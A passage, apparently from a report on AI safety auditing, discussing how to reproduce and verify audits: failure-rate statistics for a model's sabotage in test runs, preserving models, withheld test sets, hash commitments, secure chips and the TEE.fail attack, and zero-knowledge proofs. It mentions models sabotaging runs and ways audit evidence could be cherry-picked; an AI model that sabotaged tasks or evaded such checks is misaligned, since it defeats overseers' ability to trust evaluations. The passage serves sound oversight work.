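| 6 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

If the two teams used the same method, combining their results is most informative. Three failures in 600 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.5%.

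The two teams' results can be compatible with each other and still count against the developer's claim. Suppose the developer claimed that the model sabotages fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a team would see three or more failures in 300 runs only about 0.4% of the time, so the second team's result is strong evidence against the claim. The first team's result gives the claim little support, because a model that failed five times as often would still complete 300 runs without a failure 22% of the time. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the first team would have needed about 3,000 runs without a failure.

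All these figures assume that the runs are independent. If the auditor ran each of 30 tasks ten times, the model might behave the same way on all ten runs of a task. In the worst case, 300 successful runs would provide no more evidence than 30, and the true failure rate across similar tasks could be almost 10%. A report should therefore give the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

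### What gets in the way

A second team can't repeat a test if the developer has withdrawn the model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave less than a week's notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred research papers had used. After complaints, it kept access open for researchers. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise doesn't require it to let outsiders run them.

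If a system's safety depends on filters and other software, reproducing its audit requires preserving those along with the model's weights. Auditors also test versions that are never released, such as those with their safeguards removed. An agreement between auditor and developer could require the developer to keep the whole tested system working for, say, two years and to give a second team access during that time.

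Some test items are too dangerous to publish, and others would leak into training data if published. ISED therefore recommends withholding a large part of most test sets. For dangerous material, it suggests publishing how the evaluators made and checked the questions, and perhaps some harmless artificial examples. These details help readers judge the test but don't let them repeat it.

The cost of reproducing a safety report depends on which parts of the work a second team has to redo. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so repeating all 12 runs might cost about $2,000. Building a similar network would cost far more, because specialists would have to design it and check it for accidental weaknesses. An auditor that shares its test environment therefore saves the second team most of the expense.

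Few organisations have both the computers and the model access needed to reproduce a safety report. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each of the three joint exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the network's only African member, progressed from grading answers to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. In twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. Some used free computing credits, which a supplier can withdraw. Publishing complete instructions would be of limited use to such teams.

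Interviews are the hardest evidence to reproduce. METR held about fifteen during its stay at Anthropic. A second auditor could interview the same people, but their opinions might have changed, and they would already know what the first auditor had concluded. No one can rerun a company's past decision to release a model, either. The second auditor can instead read the original notes, compare what people said with dated records, and form its own judgement before seeing the first auditor's. If both reach the same conclusion, readers at least know it didn't depend on one auditor's interpretation.

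### Checks that don't require full publication

The simplest way to check confidential evidence is to show it to a second auditor who agrees to keep it secret. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers give dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in their reports.

With enough access, a second auditor could carry out all three checks, but readers should know which ones it did. "We reviewed the evidence" could mean that it read a summary or that it reran every test. The second auditor can check a random sample of transcripts instead of all of them. If the first auditor misgraded 5% of its transcripts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The second auditor should draw the sample itself, so that the first can't choose its best work.

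Another option is to let an outside organisation run private tests on many developers' models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies submit their private tests to such organisations, which would publish the results but not the questions. Outsiders could then see whether a test that makes one company's model look safe also makes its competitors' models look safe.

An auditor can preserve its evidence in a sealed deposit. When it publishes its report, it gives the transcripts, code and notes to a trusted third party, which opens them on an agreed date or if a serious dispute arises. The evidence then survives even if the auditor loses its own copy or the developer ends the contract. But nobody can use the deposit to check the report until it is opened. Even then, unless it includes a working copy of the model, others can only recompute the results from the stored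 evidence, not rerun the tests. Few developers would hand over a copy, because the model is their most valuable property.

An auditor can also publish a hash of its evidence to show that it hasn't changed the evidence since. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files that produce the same string under the most widely used modern standard. If the auditor publishes the hash of its test plan before the tests and the hash of its transcripts straight afterwards, a second auditor can later recalculate both hashes from the files and check whether they match.

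Publishing a file's hash takes almost no work and reveals almost nothing about the file, provided that nobody can guess its contents. If the file contained only the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched, so the auditor should add some random text before hashing. The auditor could also hash each transcript separately, so that it could later reveal one without revealing the others.

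A hash doesn't prove that the evidence is true or complete. An auditor could invent transcripts and publish their hash. An auditor could also run five sets of tests, publish a hash for each in a different place, and later report only the set with the best results. A public register that listed all the hashes for an audit together would make it easier to notice the four unreported sets.

Secure computing environments could let an auditor test a developer's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. They run on computers with special chips that keep a program's data hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads its questions, and the only outputs are the scores and a signed statement of which program ran. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a working prototype, *Attestable Audits*, and used it to run standard tests on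 a Llama model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes secure evaluation infrastructure among its topics.

This approach works best for a fixed set of questions and is less suitable for an auditor who wants to spend weeks exploring, or for an agent that needs to use many other systems. Everyone also has to trust the chips. In October 2025, American researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, which a developer would have when testing its model in its own data centre. An audit meant to guard against a dishonest developer should therefore use somebody else's machines.

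Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust the chips. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to its model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer, without revealing the weights. Anyone with the right software can check the proof. A customer could use the same method to confirm that the model on sale is the one the auditor tested.

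The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model was computed correctly. An ordinary AI server could run the pass itself in seconds or less. Methods may have improved since, but frontier models are much larger, and agents may generate millions of tokens in one attempt. For now, proving a few randomly chosen answers from an audit is more realistic than proving them all.

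A proof that a model produced an answer doesn't show that the answer is typical. A developer could ask the same question a hundred times and publish a proof for only the most reassuring answer. To prevent this, the auditor would have to decide before the test which random numbers the model will use to choose its words.

Without waiting for any of this technology, an auditor could publish a hash of its transcripts on the day it finishes testing, then let a second auditor choose 60 transcripts to regrade and a few tasks to rerun. This might add a week to an audit, and the first auditor could publish the second's findings in the same report.
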